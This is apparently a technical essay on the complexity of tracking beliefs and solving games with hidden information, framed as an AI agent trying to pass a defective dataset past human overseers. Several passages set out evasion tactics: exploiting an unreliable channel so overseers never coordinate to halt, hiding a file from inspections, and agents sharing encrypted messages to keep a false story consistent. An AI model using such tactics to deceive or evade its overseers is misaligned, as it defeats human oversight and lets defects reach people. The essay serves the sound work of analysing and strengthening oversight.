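The links in this proof are all equivalence relations, so no agent in it has a false belief. The actions change no facts and have preconditions of depth 1, which puts them in T(1, −1), the class for which Achilleos proved in April 2026 that plan existence is undecidable. Following a given plan is far easier, but still hard.

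The problem can be hard even with few agents, although the construction adds one for each variable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, de Haan and van de Pol (2018) proved that two agents and three basic facts are enough for PSPACE-hardness, even if every action is a semi-private announcement. In such an announcement, some agents learn which of two statements is true, and the others see them learn it without finding out which. For example, an overseer may watch the agent open a test result that she cannot read. Tracking who knows what can become hard even though she sees every action take place.

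De Haan and van de Pol found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem with a single agent whose links form equivalence relations, if no action changes facts and the record shows exactly which event occurred. If the record leaves the event uncertain, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for one agent. A gap in the log can therefore make an overseer's task harder than another participant would.

### The seven quantities

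The statement in the first proof nests one belief operator for each variable, so the nesting might be what makes the problem hard. Many cognitive scientists have suspected that nesting is what makes theory of mind hard in general. To test this, van de Pol and colleagues chose seven quantities and asked which must be kept small for the problem to be tractable.

| Symbol | Quantity | Value for the false report |
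|---|---|---|
| a | number of agents | 2 |
| c | size of the largest precondition | 2 |
| e | largest number of events in an action | 2 |
| f | length of the statement | 3 |
| o | modal depth of the statement | 1 |
| p | number of basic facts | 1 |
| u | number of actions | 1 |

(The sizes count facts, "not", "and" and belief operators, so "O believes ¬d" has length 3.)

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some of these quantities if an algorithm solves it in time g × q, where g depends only on those quantities and q is a polynomial in the size of the whole input.

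Van de Pol and colleagues found that, among the combinations they could settle, only those that include both e, the maximum number of events per action, and u, the number of actions, are tractable. Each action multiplies the number of worlds by at most e, so u actions multiply it by at most eᵘ. With 3 events per action and 10 actions, this factor is at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A state that starts with two worlds then ends with at most 118,098, so a computer can build it and check the statement.

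The bound depends on the product of the numbers of events at each step. An action that everyone observes has one event, so it contributes a factor of 1. A log of 200 steps, with 190 public and 10 having three possible events each, therefore has a factor of at most 3^10 = 59,049. To keep belief tracking feasible, an overseer has to limit only the number of steps whose outcome somebody cannot see.

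### Is the order of belief the problem?

Limiting the depth of the statement does not by itself make prediction easy. Suppose the agent sets 30 switches to on or off where the overseer cannot see them. Each action has two events, one for on and one for off, so she ends up considering over a billion combinations possible. A safety filter is disabled if the combination satisfies a certain logical formula. Whether she considers it possible that the filter is off is a depth-1 question, because it concerns only her own view of the switches. But answering it means determining whether any combination satisfies the formula, which is an NP-complete problem. Van de Pol and colleagues use a construction of this kind, with further actions that test the formula piece by piece so that the final statement stays short.

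They concluded that the order of belief is not a source of intractability. The problem is tractable at any order if e and u are small, and it remains hard if only o is small. They added that higher orders may still be difficult for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

The seven quantities give 128 combinations, and 14 were still open when Bolander and Lequen (2022) set out to settle them in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*. They first proved that no combination without u is tractable. Their construction represents a computer's tape as a chain of worlds, and a single action carries out every possible next step. After n repetitions, the state contains every position the computer could have reached in n steps, while the other six quantities remain constant. So even a record of one simple action repeated many times can be hard to follow.

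They found a second way to make the problem tractable, which allows any number of events per action but limits the number of agents (a), the size of the preconditions (c), the length of the statement (f), the number of facts (p) and the number of actions (u). The algorithm contracts the state after every action, as in depth-bounded planning, and never needs to preserve more than o + uc levels of belief.

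The article lists a, c, o, p and u as an insufficient combination, but its algorithm shows that they are sufficient. Checking a long statement in a small state takes only polynomial time, so the algorithm needs a limit on the statement's depth but not on its length. The article's proof that the five are insufficient treats the statement's depth as fixed, although it grows with the number of variables. Their sufficiency agrees with later results on depth-bounded planning, and Bolander noted in 2023 that none of the five can be dropped. If these five are sufficient, 35 of the 128 combinations are tractable, namely the 32 that include both e and u, and three others. The *Journal of Logic and Computation* published a *Correction to: Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* in 2025.

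Depth does sometimes matter. When agents, facts and actions are few and preconditions are short, but actions can have many events, tracking beliefs is tractable if the statement is shallow and hard if its depth is unlimited.

Bolander and Lequen suggest that the real source of the difficulty may be depth after all, meaning the depth of the reasoning needed to reach an answer. This can exceed the depth of the question. "Does O believe that the data are sound?" has depth 1, but, as in depth-bounded planning, each use of an alarm that depends on what O knows can add a level. The problem is tractable if this depth, the number of agents and the number of facts are all limited. The limit on facts is necessary because the switches make the problem hard with only one level of reasoning. The guarantee also involves a tower of exponentials that gets taller with each level, so the factor eᵘ is more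 useful for most records.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Several of these results depend on unproved assumptions about computation, and a related assumption was proved false in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a formula whose clauses each have up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October with an algorithm that, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent and a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic independently found an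 algorithm with the same bound.

The proofs of undecidability and PSPACE-completeness are reductions that never used the hypothesis, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not affect them. The claim that particular running times are close to the best possible does lose support. For example, a 3-SAT formula with n variables translates into a record of n actions with two events each, so a belief-tracking algorithm that replaced the factor 2ᵘ with something much smaller, such as 2^(u / log u), would have contradicted the hypothesis. That contradiction is no longer an argument against such an algorithm, although nobody has found one as a result.

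The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, still supports a slightly weaker argument. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends returning to this hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Under it, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. By the same translation, it would rule out a factor of 2^(u^0.99) for tracking beliefs.

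The algorithm changes nothing for an overseer with a real computer. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every assignment whenever the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

A typical problem in the class W[1] is to find k people in a network who all know one another, with k as the parameter. Trying every group of k people among n takes about nᵏ steps. Computer scientists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, which they write as FPT ≠ W[1]. Bolander and Lequen, like Van de Pol and colleagues, rely on this belief for every hardness result in which they limit u but not e.

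The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] but does not show that it is false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that a version of the hypothesis is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class inside W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version, so the problems in M[1] are fixed-parameter tractable. The known methods do not extend this result to all of W[1], and Molter assumes FPT ≠ W[1] to recover bounds that once relied on the refuted hypothesis.

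| Result | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan existence is undecidable in general | none | stands |
| Belief tracking is PSPACE-complete | none | stands |
| Belief tracking takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ PSPACE | assumption still open |
| Limiting everything except the number of actions is not enough | P ≠ NP | assumption still open |
| Limiting a, c, f, o and u is not enough | FPT ≠ W[1] | assumption still open, with less support |
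| No algorithm reduces 2ᵘ to 2^(u / log u) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | support lost |

### Messages that never suffice

An overseer who can compute beliefs to depth 10 can answer "what does she believe about his beliefs?", but may still be unable to predict what people will do. Ariel Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned the coordinated attack into a game with probabilities in which no finite depth is enough.

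The following version has simpler payoffs. Two overseers, Maya and Lena, can each vote to halt the release of a dataset. If the data have a defect and both vote to halt, each gains 2. An overseer who votes to halt loses 3 if the other does not, or if the data are sound. An overseer who does not vote to halt gets 0. The data have a defect with probability 0.3, and only Maya can see it. If there is a defect, her computer sends Lena a message, Lena's computer confirms it, Maya's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. On average the computers send ten messages. Each overseer can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

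If Maya sees no defect, she lets the release go ahead. If Lena has received nothing, either the data are sound (probability 0.7) or they have a defect and the first message got lost (probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). She therefore gives a defect a probability of 0.03/0.73, about 0.04, and lets the release go ahead too.

Next, suppose Maya has seen a defect but has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that her message got lost is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. In that case Lena has received nothing and will not vote to halt. Even if Lena votes to halt in the other case, Maya's expected payoff from voting to halt is only 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3, or about −0.63. She does better to let the release go ahead, although she knows about the defect.

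Lena faces the same problem if she has received and confirmed the first message but heard nothing more. There is a 0.53 probability that her confirmation was lost, in which case Maya is in the position just described and will not vote to halt, so Lena doesn't either. The same calculation applies after every later message, so neither overseer votes to halt, however many messages arrive.

If somebody had publicly announced the defect to both of them, voting to halt together would have been an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing only her own vote. After a hundred messages, both know about the defect, both know that both know, and so on for nearly a hundred levels. An observer who compared only those levels would find the same beliefs as after a public announcement, but the two voters' behaviour can be the opposite.

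A more reliable channel does not help, because a player who gets no reply always thinks it more likely than not that her own message was lost. If the probability of loss is ε, she gives this a probability of 1/(2 − ε), which is still 0.50025 when only one message in a thousand gets lost. The penalty for acting alone does matter. If it were 1 instead of 3 for a lone vote to halt, Maya could expect 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 1, about 0.42, from halting, and halting would be possible after a single message.

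This gives a deceptive agent an option that an overseer might not look for. If the agent wants the release to go ahead, it may be enough to make the two overseers discuss the defect over a channel that sometimes fails, so that each is unsure whether the other will act. Both overseers can know about the defect, because the agent conceals only a fact many levels up, about whether one knows that the other knows, and so on.

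The calculation assumes that both overseers reason through every step, but Rubinstein doubted that real players would. He found it hard to imagine that somebody with 17 messages on her screen would still refuse to coordinate when the risk is small. So an overseer may predict people better with a model that stops after a few levels of reasoning, but that model gives the wrong answer for an agent that reasons through every step.

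In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* (2007), Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that the problem is general. An action is rationalizable if it remains after repeatedly removing every action that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others might still do. When the defect is common knowledge between the two overseers, voting to halt and letting the release go ahead are both rationalizable, because each is the best reply to an overseer who does the same. Rubinstein's messages produce beliefs that closely resemble common knowledge of the defect, but under those beliefs only letting the release go ahead is rationalizable.

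Weinstein and Yildiz showed that one can do this for any rationalizable action. For any number of levels k, there are beliefs that match the original ones as closely as one likes up to level k but make that action the only rationalizable one. The theorem requires that, for each action, the players cannot completely rule out circumstances in which it would be best whatever the others did. In the example, there would have to be some conceivable case in which a single vote to halt is enough.

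So if an overseer knows somebody's beliefs only up to level k, however large k is, she cannot safely predict which of the rationalizable actions that person will take. She can still exclude the other actions, because an action that is not rationalizable for some set of beliefs is also not rationalizable for any beliefs that agree with them closely up to a high enough level. The theorem proves only that the troublesome beliefs exist, not that they are likely, and an overseer may have good evidence that nobody holds them.

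### Can one model contain every possible belief?

If no finite number of levels is enough, an overseer might want a model that includes every level, with every belief she and the agent could have about each other. Whether such a model exists depends on what counts as a belief.

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, proved that it does not exist for one natural notion. They say that Bob *assumes* a statement if it is the strongest thing he believes about Ann, so that everything else he believes about her follows from it. Now consider this description:

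Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob assumes "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". If she does believe that his assumption is wrong, then, because she knows her own beliefs, she can tell that the assumption she attributes to him is true, so she does not believe that it is wrong. If she does not believe that it is wrong, she can tell that the assumption she attributes to him is false, so she does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so this combination of beliefs is impossible.

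Each part of the description seems harmless, and a model that contained every possible belief would have to include it. Counting is enough to rule out models in which any set of one player's states of mind can be what the other believes possible. If Ann can be in one of three states of mind, Bob could take any of seven non-empty sets of them to be the possible ones, so he needs at least seven states of mind. Ann then needs at least 127, and so on. The same argument works for infinite sets. Brandenburger and Keisler showed that including only beliefs that somebody can put into words does not solve the problem if the players can use the full first-order language that describes the model, with "not", "every" and "some". Any such model has a hole, meaning a statement that is true of some possible state of one player but that the other player can never assume.

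It follows that no model of this kind, even an infinite one, can list everything the agent might assume about its overseer. The theorem does not identify any particular deceptive plan that the overseer would miss. Its example is a belief about beliefs that refers to itself, and an agent can plan to pass off a defective dataset without such a belief.

The answer is different when beliefs are probabilities. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, built a model with no holes in the corresponding sense. A player's first-order belief assigns a probability to each possible fact, such as 0.3 to a defect. Her second-order belief is a joint probability distribution over the facts and the other player's first-order beliefs, and it must also give the defect a probability of 0.3. Her third-order belief covers the facts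 and the other player's first two orders, and so on. A *type* is an infinite sequence of beliefs, one of each order, that agree with one another in this way.

Mertens and Zamir proved that every type corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the facts and the other player's types, and that every such distribution belongs to some type. The model therefore contains a type of agent for any probabilities the agent might give to the overseer's states of mind. This does not contradict Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem, because Mertens and Zamir allow probabilities only for a well-behaved family of sets of types and do not require that a player can assume every statement in the language that describes the model.

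An overseer who works with probabilities thus has a complete model, but she can't use it to determine which type of agent she is dealing with. She can learn at most the first few entries of an infinite sequence, which is the situation Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem covers.

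## Games in which the overseer reacts

Suppose an agent intends to report on Monday that its dataset is sound and to release it on Tuesday, but the overseer may order an inspection in between. A fixed plan doesn't account for this, so the agent needs a strategy. A strategy is winning if it achieves the agent's goal whatever the overseer does.

A winning strategy for the agent always gets the defect past the overseer, and one for the overseer, or a team of overseers, always catches it. When the players can hide things from each other, there may be no winning strategy for either side, so showing that one side has none doesn't prove that the other has one.

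### Two guarantees that can both be missing

Suppose the agent hides a defective file in one of four folders in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Each day the overseer opens one folder. Each night the agent can leave the file where it is or move it to a neighbouring folder. The overseer wins if she ever finds it.

If the agent learns each night which folder the overseer will open next, it has a winning strategy, which is to move the file only when it is in that folder. If she keeps her choice secret, neither has a winning strategy. Any folder the agent uses might be the one she opens, and whatever order she opens the folders in, the file could be in a different folder each time.

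The two sides can still have very different chances of success. If the overseer picks a folder at random each day, she has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the file wherever it is, so its chance of staying hidden for 30 days is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. She can therefore catch the agent almost every time even when there is a proof that she has no winning strategy. The results on winning strategies below exclude random choices, which appear only in the probabilistic models at the end.

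### Tracking the possible positions

If the agent has to move the file every night, the overseer can guarantee a win by opening folders 2, 3, 3 and 2, in that order.

| Day | Where the file could be | She opens | Left if it is not there | After the night's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | none | |

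The table tracks the set of positions she considers possible, rather than the file's actual position, which is hidden from her. John Reif used this idea in 1979 to show that two-player games with hidden information are decidable if they have finitely many positions. She always knows this set, so an algorithm can solve the new game by working backwards from the sets in which she has won. Four folders form only 15 non-empty sets, so the search must end, even when she cannot guarantee a win. For example, she cannot guarantee one if the file may stay where it is, because the possibilities left after each check grow back to all four folders overnight.

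The drawback is that the number of sets can be close to 2ᵐ for m positions. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) note in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* that Reif showed that deciding whether a player can force the game into a winning position is EXPTIME-complete with hidden information, but takes only polynomial time when everything is visible. Both bounds are in terms of the number of positions, which may be huge. A system with 20 on/off switches has over a million positions, and the number of sets of those positions has 315,653 digits.

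Whether a player has a winning strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent knows, because the strategy has to succeed against every legal sequence of moves, including moves that an ignorant opponent would make only by luck. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, point out that one can replace all the opponents with a single player who sees everything, without changing whether a winning strategy exists.

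An overseer who hides her checks can use this method to find out whether a single agent could still be certain of beating her. The agent is now the player who must track which checks she may have carried out. Hiding a check never gives the agent a new winning strategy, because anything it can do without seeing the checks it could also do while seeing them. Hiding a check may remove a winning strategy, as in the folder game, but it also requires more computation, because the method must now work with sets of possible situations instead of a single one the agent can see in full.

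### Two players with separate information

Tracking the set of possible positions does not work for a team whose members see different things. Suppose two overseers, Maya and Lena, have different logs and must catch the agent together without communicating. Maya's best action depends on what Lena will do, which depends on what Lena has seen and what she expects Maya to do. The set of possible positions leaves out most of this information.

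Gary Peterson and Reif proved in 1979 that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether a team of two has a winning strategy against a third player. Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001) extended this work in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*. The difficulty comes from the history that each player remembers and the other has not seen, which can grow without limit even when the game has a fixed, finite number of positions. With growing epistemic states, the difficulty came from an unlimited playing field.

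Coulombe and Lynch (2018), in *Cooperating in Video Games?*, reduced the problem to a simple game played on a finite automaton that reads 0s and 1s. Some of the automaton's states are wins for the team, and others are wins for its opponent. In each round the opponent enters two bits. One team member learns only the first bit and enters a bit in reply, and the other learns only the second and does the same. Whether the team can force a win is undecidable. They then showed how to build this game inside levels of Team Fortress 2 and Mario Kart, so whether a team can force a win in those games is also undecidable.

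Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, found the same obstacle in program design. No algorithm can always decide, for a given network of processors and a specification, whether the processors can be programmed to jointly satisfy the specification for every external input.

### An interrogation that checks a computation

Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005), in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, give a proof of this that resembles questioning two suspects. Here it is restated for two AI agents, A and B, in separate rooms. The overseer can tell each of them to start whenever she likes, and neither learns when the other started. After its signal, each agent has to write out the run of a certain computer program, one line per step, where a line gives the complete contents of the machine's memory. The agents win if they never break these rules:

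- An agent's first two lines are the correct first two steps.
- If A and B begin a line at the same moment, and one line is the step that follows the other, then their next lines must also be one step apart.
- Each agent eventually writes that the program has halted.

The overseer needs only a small, fixed amount of memory to check the rules, because each step of the program changes the program's memory in just one place, and the overseer can compare two lines symbol by symbol as they appear.

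Suppose the overseer starts B later than A by exactly the time it takes to write line 1. B then writes line 1 while A writes line 2. A is one step ahead, so its line 3 has to follow from B's correct line 2. But A cannot tell whether B started at that moment, so A has to get line 3 right every time, and so does B. By delaying B for the length of line 2 instead, the overseer can make A's line 4 follow from B's correct line 3, and so on. The agents can be sure of passing only if they write out the true run. They therefore have a winning strategy if and only if the program halts, so whether they have one is undecidable.

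If the agents could hear each other's signals, they would know which lines the overseer was going to compare and could invent lines that passed. But letting them read each other's answers is not enough to make the problem decidable. Finkbeiner and Schewe give each agent a secret key and apply the rules to the decrypted text, so an agent can see what the other wrote without learning what it means. Making all messages between AI agents public therefore does not necessarily remove the private information that causes the difficulty.

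Since all opponents can be merged into one, only the number of separately informed players on the side that seeks the guarantee matters. For games with finitely many positions this gives:

| Players | Can the AI side be certain to win? | Can the overseers be certain to win? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, one overseer | decidable | decidable |
| Several separately informed AIs, one overseer | undecidable | decidable |
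| One AI, several separately informed overseers | decidable | undecidable |
| Several of each | undecidable | undecidable |

Separating AI agents makes it harder for them to keep a false story consistent, which is why investigators separate suspects. It also removes any general method for finding out whether they could do it. If the agents share everything they see, they count as a single player and the question is decidable, but the answer may then be that they can always win. Agents that cannot coordinate would usually be safer, even if nobody can prove that they are unable to.

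A search can still find winning strategies in many undecidable cases. Finkbeiner and Schewe note that if the players have a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, trying all such strategies will eventually find it. As with plans, failing to find a strategy doesn't prove that none exists. Some goals must be maintained forever, such as never letting the overseer learn of a defect, and a winning strategy for these may require infinite memory. Without the rule about halting, A and B can always win by writing out the true run, but if the run uses more and more memory, they will too.

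### Putting the players in order

The problem becomes decidable again if the team has hierarchical information, meaning that the players can be ordered so that each observes everything the next one observes. For example, a lead overseer might read every log, her deputy might read all but the confidential ones, and a contractor might read only the public ones.

The lead overseer can then work out what the deputy has seen and therefore what he will do, and the deputy can do the same for the contractor. One algorithm for solving such a game first treats the lead overseer as making all the moves. It finds the winning strategies, discards those in which the deputy acts differently in situations that look the same to him, and then applies the same test to the contractor. Reif and Peterson instead apply the set construction once for each level. After one round, the positions of the game contain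 sets of the original positions, after two they contain sets of such sets, and so on.

Each level therefore adds another exponential to the computation required. Five positions have 31 non-empty sets, which in turn have over two billion non-empty sets. At the next level, the number of sets has about 646 million digits. Peterson, Reif and Azhar proved that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Pnueli and Rosner describe the problem for hierarchical systems as "nonelementarily decidable", meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the computation required for every number of levels.

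The difficulty of the analysis depends on the number of groups with different information, not the number of people. Fifty overseers who share one dashboard are no harder to analyse than one, and a player who sees everything the opponents see adds no exponential to the complexity. Reif and Peterson state that for any pattern of observation that is not hierarchical, some game with that pattern is undecidable. A hierarchy is therefore the weakest condition on observation that guarantees decidability, although many games without one are easy.

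Finkbeiner and Schewe extended this to players who pass messages over fixed channels. Their criterion for decidability is that there is no information fork, meaning two players who each receive something from outside that the other cannot fully deduce. A program can check for forks quickly. Fixing one of the two players' behaviour in advance removes the fork. If Lena follows a written procedure that everyone knows, it is decidable whether Maya can complete it into a winning strategy, even though Lena still sees things that Maya does not.

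Regular meetings can also help. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) studies processes that run at their own pace and share everything they know about the past whenever they interact. The problem is decidable if the pattern of who interacts with whom contains no cycles, and the computation required grows by one exponential for each level of the tree. So an algorithm can solve the problem for a team organised like a reporting line, in which people share everything they know when they meet, even if they see different things between meetings.

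### When the order changes

In practice, the best-informed person changes. Day and night shifts, for example, each know more about what happened during their own hours. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) proves that the problem stays decidable in three more general cases.

In the mildest version of the condition, a player need not directly observe what the next player observes, as long as she can infer it from everything she has seen so far. In another, the order can change during play, so a less-informed player can become the best informed. The most general version allows periods with no order, provided that the players' information becomes ordered again infinitely often on every possible course of the game. Two overseers who look at different logs all week and share everything every Friday would meet this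 condition.

The proof for this last case assumes that every player can observe the features of the game that determine who wins. That is a serious restriction for oversight. If the overseers win only if no defective dataset is ever released, and a defect can go unnoticed, they cannot always tell whether they have already lost. In that case, the Friday meeting doesn't guarantee that the problem is decidable.

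Checking whether a game satisfies any of these conditions takes relatively little computation, but solving the game remains nonelementary. Hierarchies are still useful when someone can choose the number of levels. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, turn questions about secrecy into games designed to be hierarchical. To check a statement such as "in some run of the system, agent i knows that agent j does not know the secret", they let each player construct one run while seeing only the runs that come earlier in the statement. If the verifying team wins, the statement is true, but the team can lose even when the statement is true.

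### Games about what somebody knows

In most of these games, winning depends on the position of a board or a machine, but in a game about deception it has to depend on the overseer's beliefs. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) describes games in which players take turns choosing epistemic actions, with a goal such as "O believes ¬d".

In the first kind of game, a controller and an environment both see everything, and the people whose beliefs matter only observe. This fits a single AI that sees everything its overseer sees. The AI is the controller, the environment chooses the overseer's reactions, and the goal refers to the overseer's beliefs. In the second kind, the observers become players who must act on what they know. The table compares both kinds with ordinary planning, where nobody reacts.

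| | Public announcements | Public actions, which can change facts | Actions that depend only on facts | Any actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without a reaction | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Strategy for one all-seeing agent | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Strategies for a team with private observations | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

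Allowing the overseer to react makes the problem harder, but for a single all-seeing agent it stays decidable for every kind of action in the table for which planning is decidable. With public announcements, for example, the number of useful moves is still limited because each one removes a possible world. But the algorithm has to find an announcement such that, for every reply, there is a further announcement, and so on. This alternation raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE.

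For actions that depend only on facts, the algorithm runs in (k + 1)-EXPTIME if the goal has modal depth k, the same bound as for planning. An overseer who bases her responses on the log can therefore still get an answer about one agent that sees everything, but not, in general, about two agents with separate private information. Maubert and colleagues prove the two-agent result by translating Coulombe and Lynch's game into actions that depend only on facts. The problem becomes decidable if the agents' information is hierarchical.

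The all-seeing agent may be able to deceive the overseer even when it has no winning strategy. If the environment can order an inspection at any time before the release, the agent has no winning strategy because an inspection might come. But an overseer who believes that the data are sound has no reason to order one, so the false report may well work on her. A more realistic model would allow an inspection only if she does not believe ¬d. Like the alarm's precondition, however, this one depends on her beliefs, so an answer is no longer guaranteed. Treating her as unpredictable keeps the problem decidable but makes the agent look weaker than it is.

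The results on teams also require every agent's links to form an equivalence relation, because it is unclear what it means for agents to act on their observations when some of their beliefs are false. These results therefore cover concealment but not false belief. The results on a single all-seeing agent do not have this restriction.

In these games the team only has to reach its goal once, but concealment usually has to last. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (Maubert, Murano and colleagues, 2020) allows goals that combine knowledge with time, such as "O never learns d". In its example, a team of drones patrols an area so that, for every zone, at least one drone always knows whether the zone is safe, while hostile agents try to keep the status of some zones secret. With public actions, deciding whether the team can achieve such a goal is 2EXPTIME-complete, so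 the time needed can be doubly exponential. The problem is also decidable if actions depend only on facts and the team's information is hierarchical.

### Responding to a known policy

Sometimes the agent knows the overseer's policy and can choose its strategy to fit. Strategy logic can express this because its formulas refer directly to strategies. Berthon and colleagues label each strategy with the observations it may use. One can then write "for every inspection policy based on the log, there is a strategy based on the log and the agent's private files that keeps the defect hidden". Since observations belong to strategies rather than players, a formula can also describe an overseer who loses a sensor halfway through the game.

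Evaluating such formulas is undecidable in general. Berthon and colleagues prove that it is decidable if each strategy in the formula can use at least as much information as those mentioned before it. The formula above satisfies this condition because the agent sees everything in the log and more. Their method can also determine whether a game has an equilibrium if the players' information is hierarchical and their strategies are not random.

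The theorem's condition fails if the inspection policy uses results that the agent cannot see and the agent uses files that the overseer cannot see, because neither strategy then has all the information of the other. The theorem no longer guarantees that an algorithm can decide whether, for every policy, the agent can find a strategy that beats it. Whether a single strategy beats every policy remains decidable with one agent and finitely many positions.

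The overseer can avoid the problem by assuming the worst about what the agent knows. Reif described looking for strategies that win even if the opponent "cheats" by using information it should not have. An overseer who finds such a strategy does not have to know what the agent can see. But she may fail to find one even when she has a policy that would work against the agent she actually faces.

### When chances matter

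The folder game showed that the lack of a guarantee can matter little once probabilities are taken into account. The standard model for a team acting under known probabilities is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Actions have random effects, each member sees only their own observations, and the team tries to maximise a shared expected score. The model has no opponent, so using it for oversight means describing the other side's behaviour by fixed probabilities, such as a 5% chance of an inspection each day.

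Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that deciding whether a team can reach a given score within a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for a team of two. NEXP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Here, a solution gives each member a strategy that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations and two actions per step, a ten-step strategy must cover 1,023 sequences, so a team of two has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible pairs of strategies, a number with 616 digits.

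For a single player, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete. NEXP-complete problems, unlike PSPACE-complete ones, are known to need more than polynomial time. The problem with separate information therefore needs more than polynomial time, even when a deadline makes it decidable. Peterson, Reif and Azhar show that the same is true without probabilities. It is NEXP-complete to decide whether a logical formula of the form "for all x1 and x2, there are y1 and y2 such that ..." is true when y1 may depend only on x1 and y2 only on x2. This is Maya and Lena's problem with one move each.

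Without a deadline, the probabilistic problem is undecidable even for one player. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2003). A player who observes nothing has to choose a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold, and no algorithm can always decide whether such a sequence exists. The set method fails here because the player has to know how likely each position is, not just which positions are possible, and even two positions allow infinitely many probability distributions.

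This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof relies on an exact threshold, and an overseer rarely needs to know whether an agent's chance of success is exactly 10% or slightly above. If later rewards count for less and less, an algorithm can calculate the best achievable score to within any chosen margin of error by ignoring rewards after a certain point.

### Modelling the other side's reasoning

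Fixed probabilities describe a thinking opponent poorly. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced interactive POMDPs, in which a player assigns probabilities to both the state of the world and models of the other player. Those models include the other player's own beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limited the nesting to a finite level. A level-0 player treats the other as a source of random events. A level-1 player believes that the other is at level 0, and so on.

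Suppose that moving the file in the folder game takes the agent a little effort. A level-0 agent thinks that each folder is equally likely to be opened, so it leaves the file where it is. A level-1 overseer expects this and opens folders 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, which is certain to find a file that does not move. A level-2 agent expects her to do this, so it starts with the file in folder 2 and moves it to folder 1 after the first day, and she never finds it. Her strategy was the best possible against a level-0 agent, but its predictability made it easy for the level-2 agent to beat.

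Solving the model at one level requires solving it at the level below for every model of the opponent that the player considers. With M models at each level, level l requires solving about M^l single-player problems, so ten models and three levels give about a thousand. The solution predicts what the agent will do, which winning strategies do not. The prediction is only as good as the overseer's starting probabilities. If she assigns zero probability to a level-2 agent, finding the folders empty will not lead her to suspect one.

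## Learning to predict a rational opponent from its past actions

If the overseer in the folder game had given a level-2 agent even a small starting probability, she could have learned from the empty folders that she was facing one. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that even a tiny starting probability can be enough in repeated games. In their setting, two players play the same game endlessly, see each other's actions, and value later rewards less. Each starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, updates them by Bayes's rule, and always plays a best response to them. If each gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition known as a grain of truth, they learn to predict each other. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

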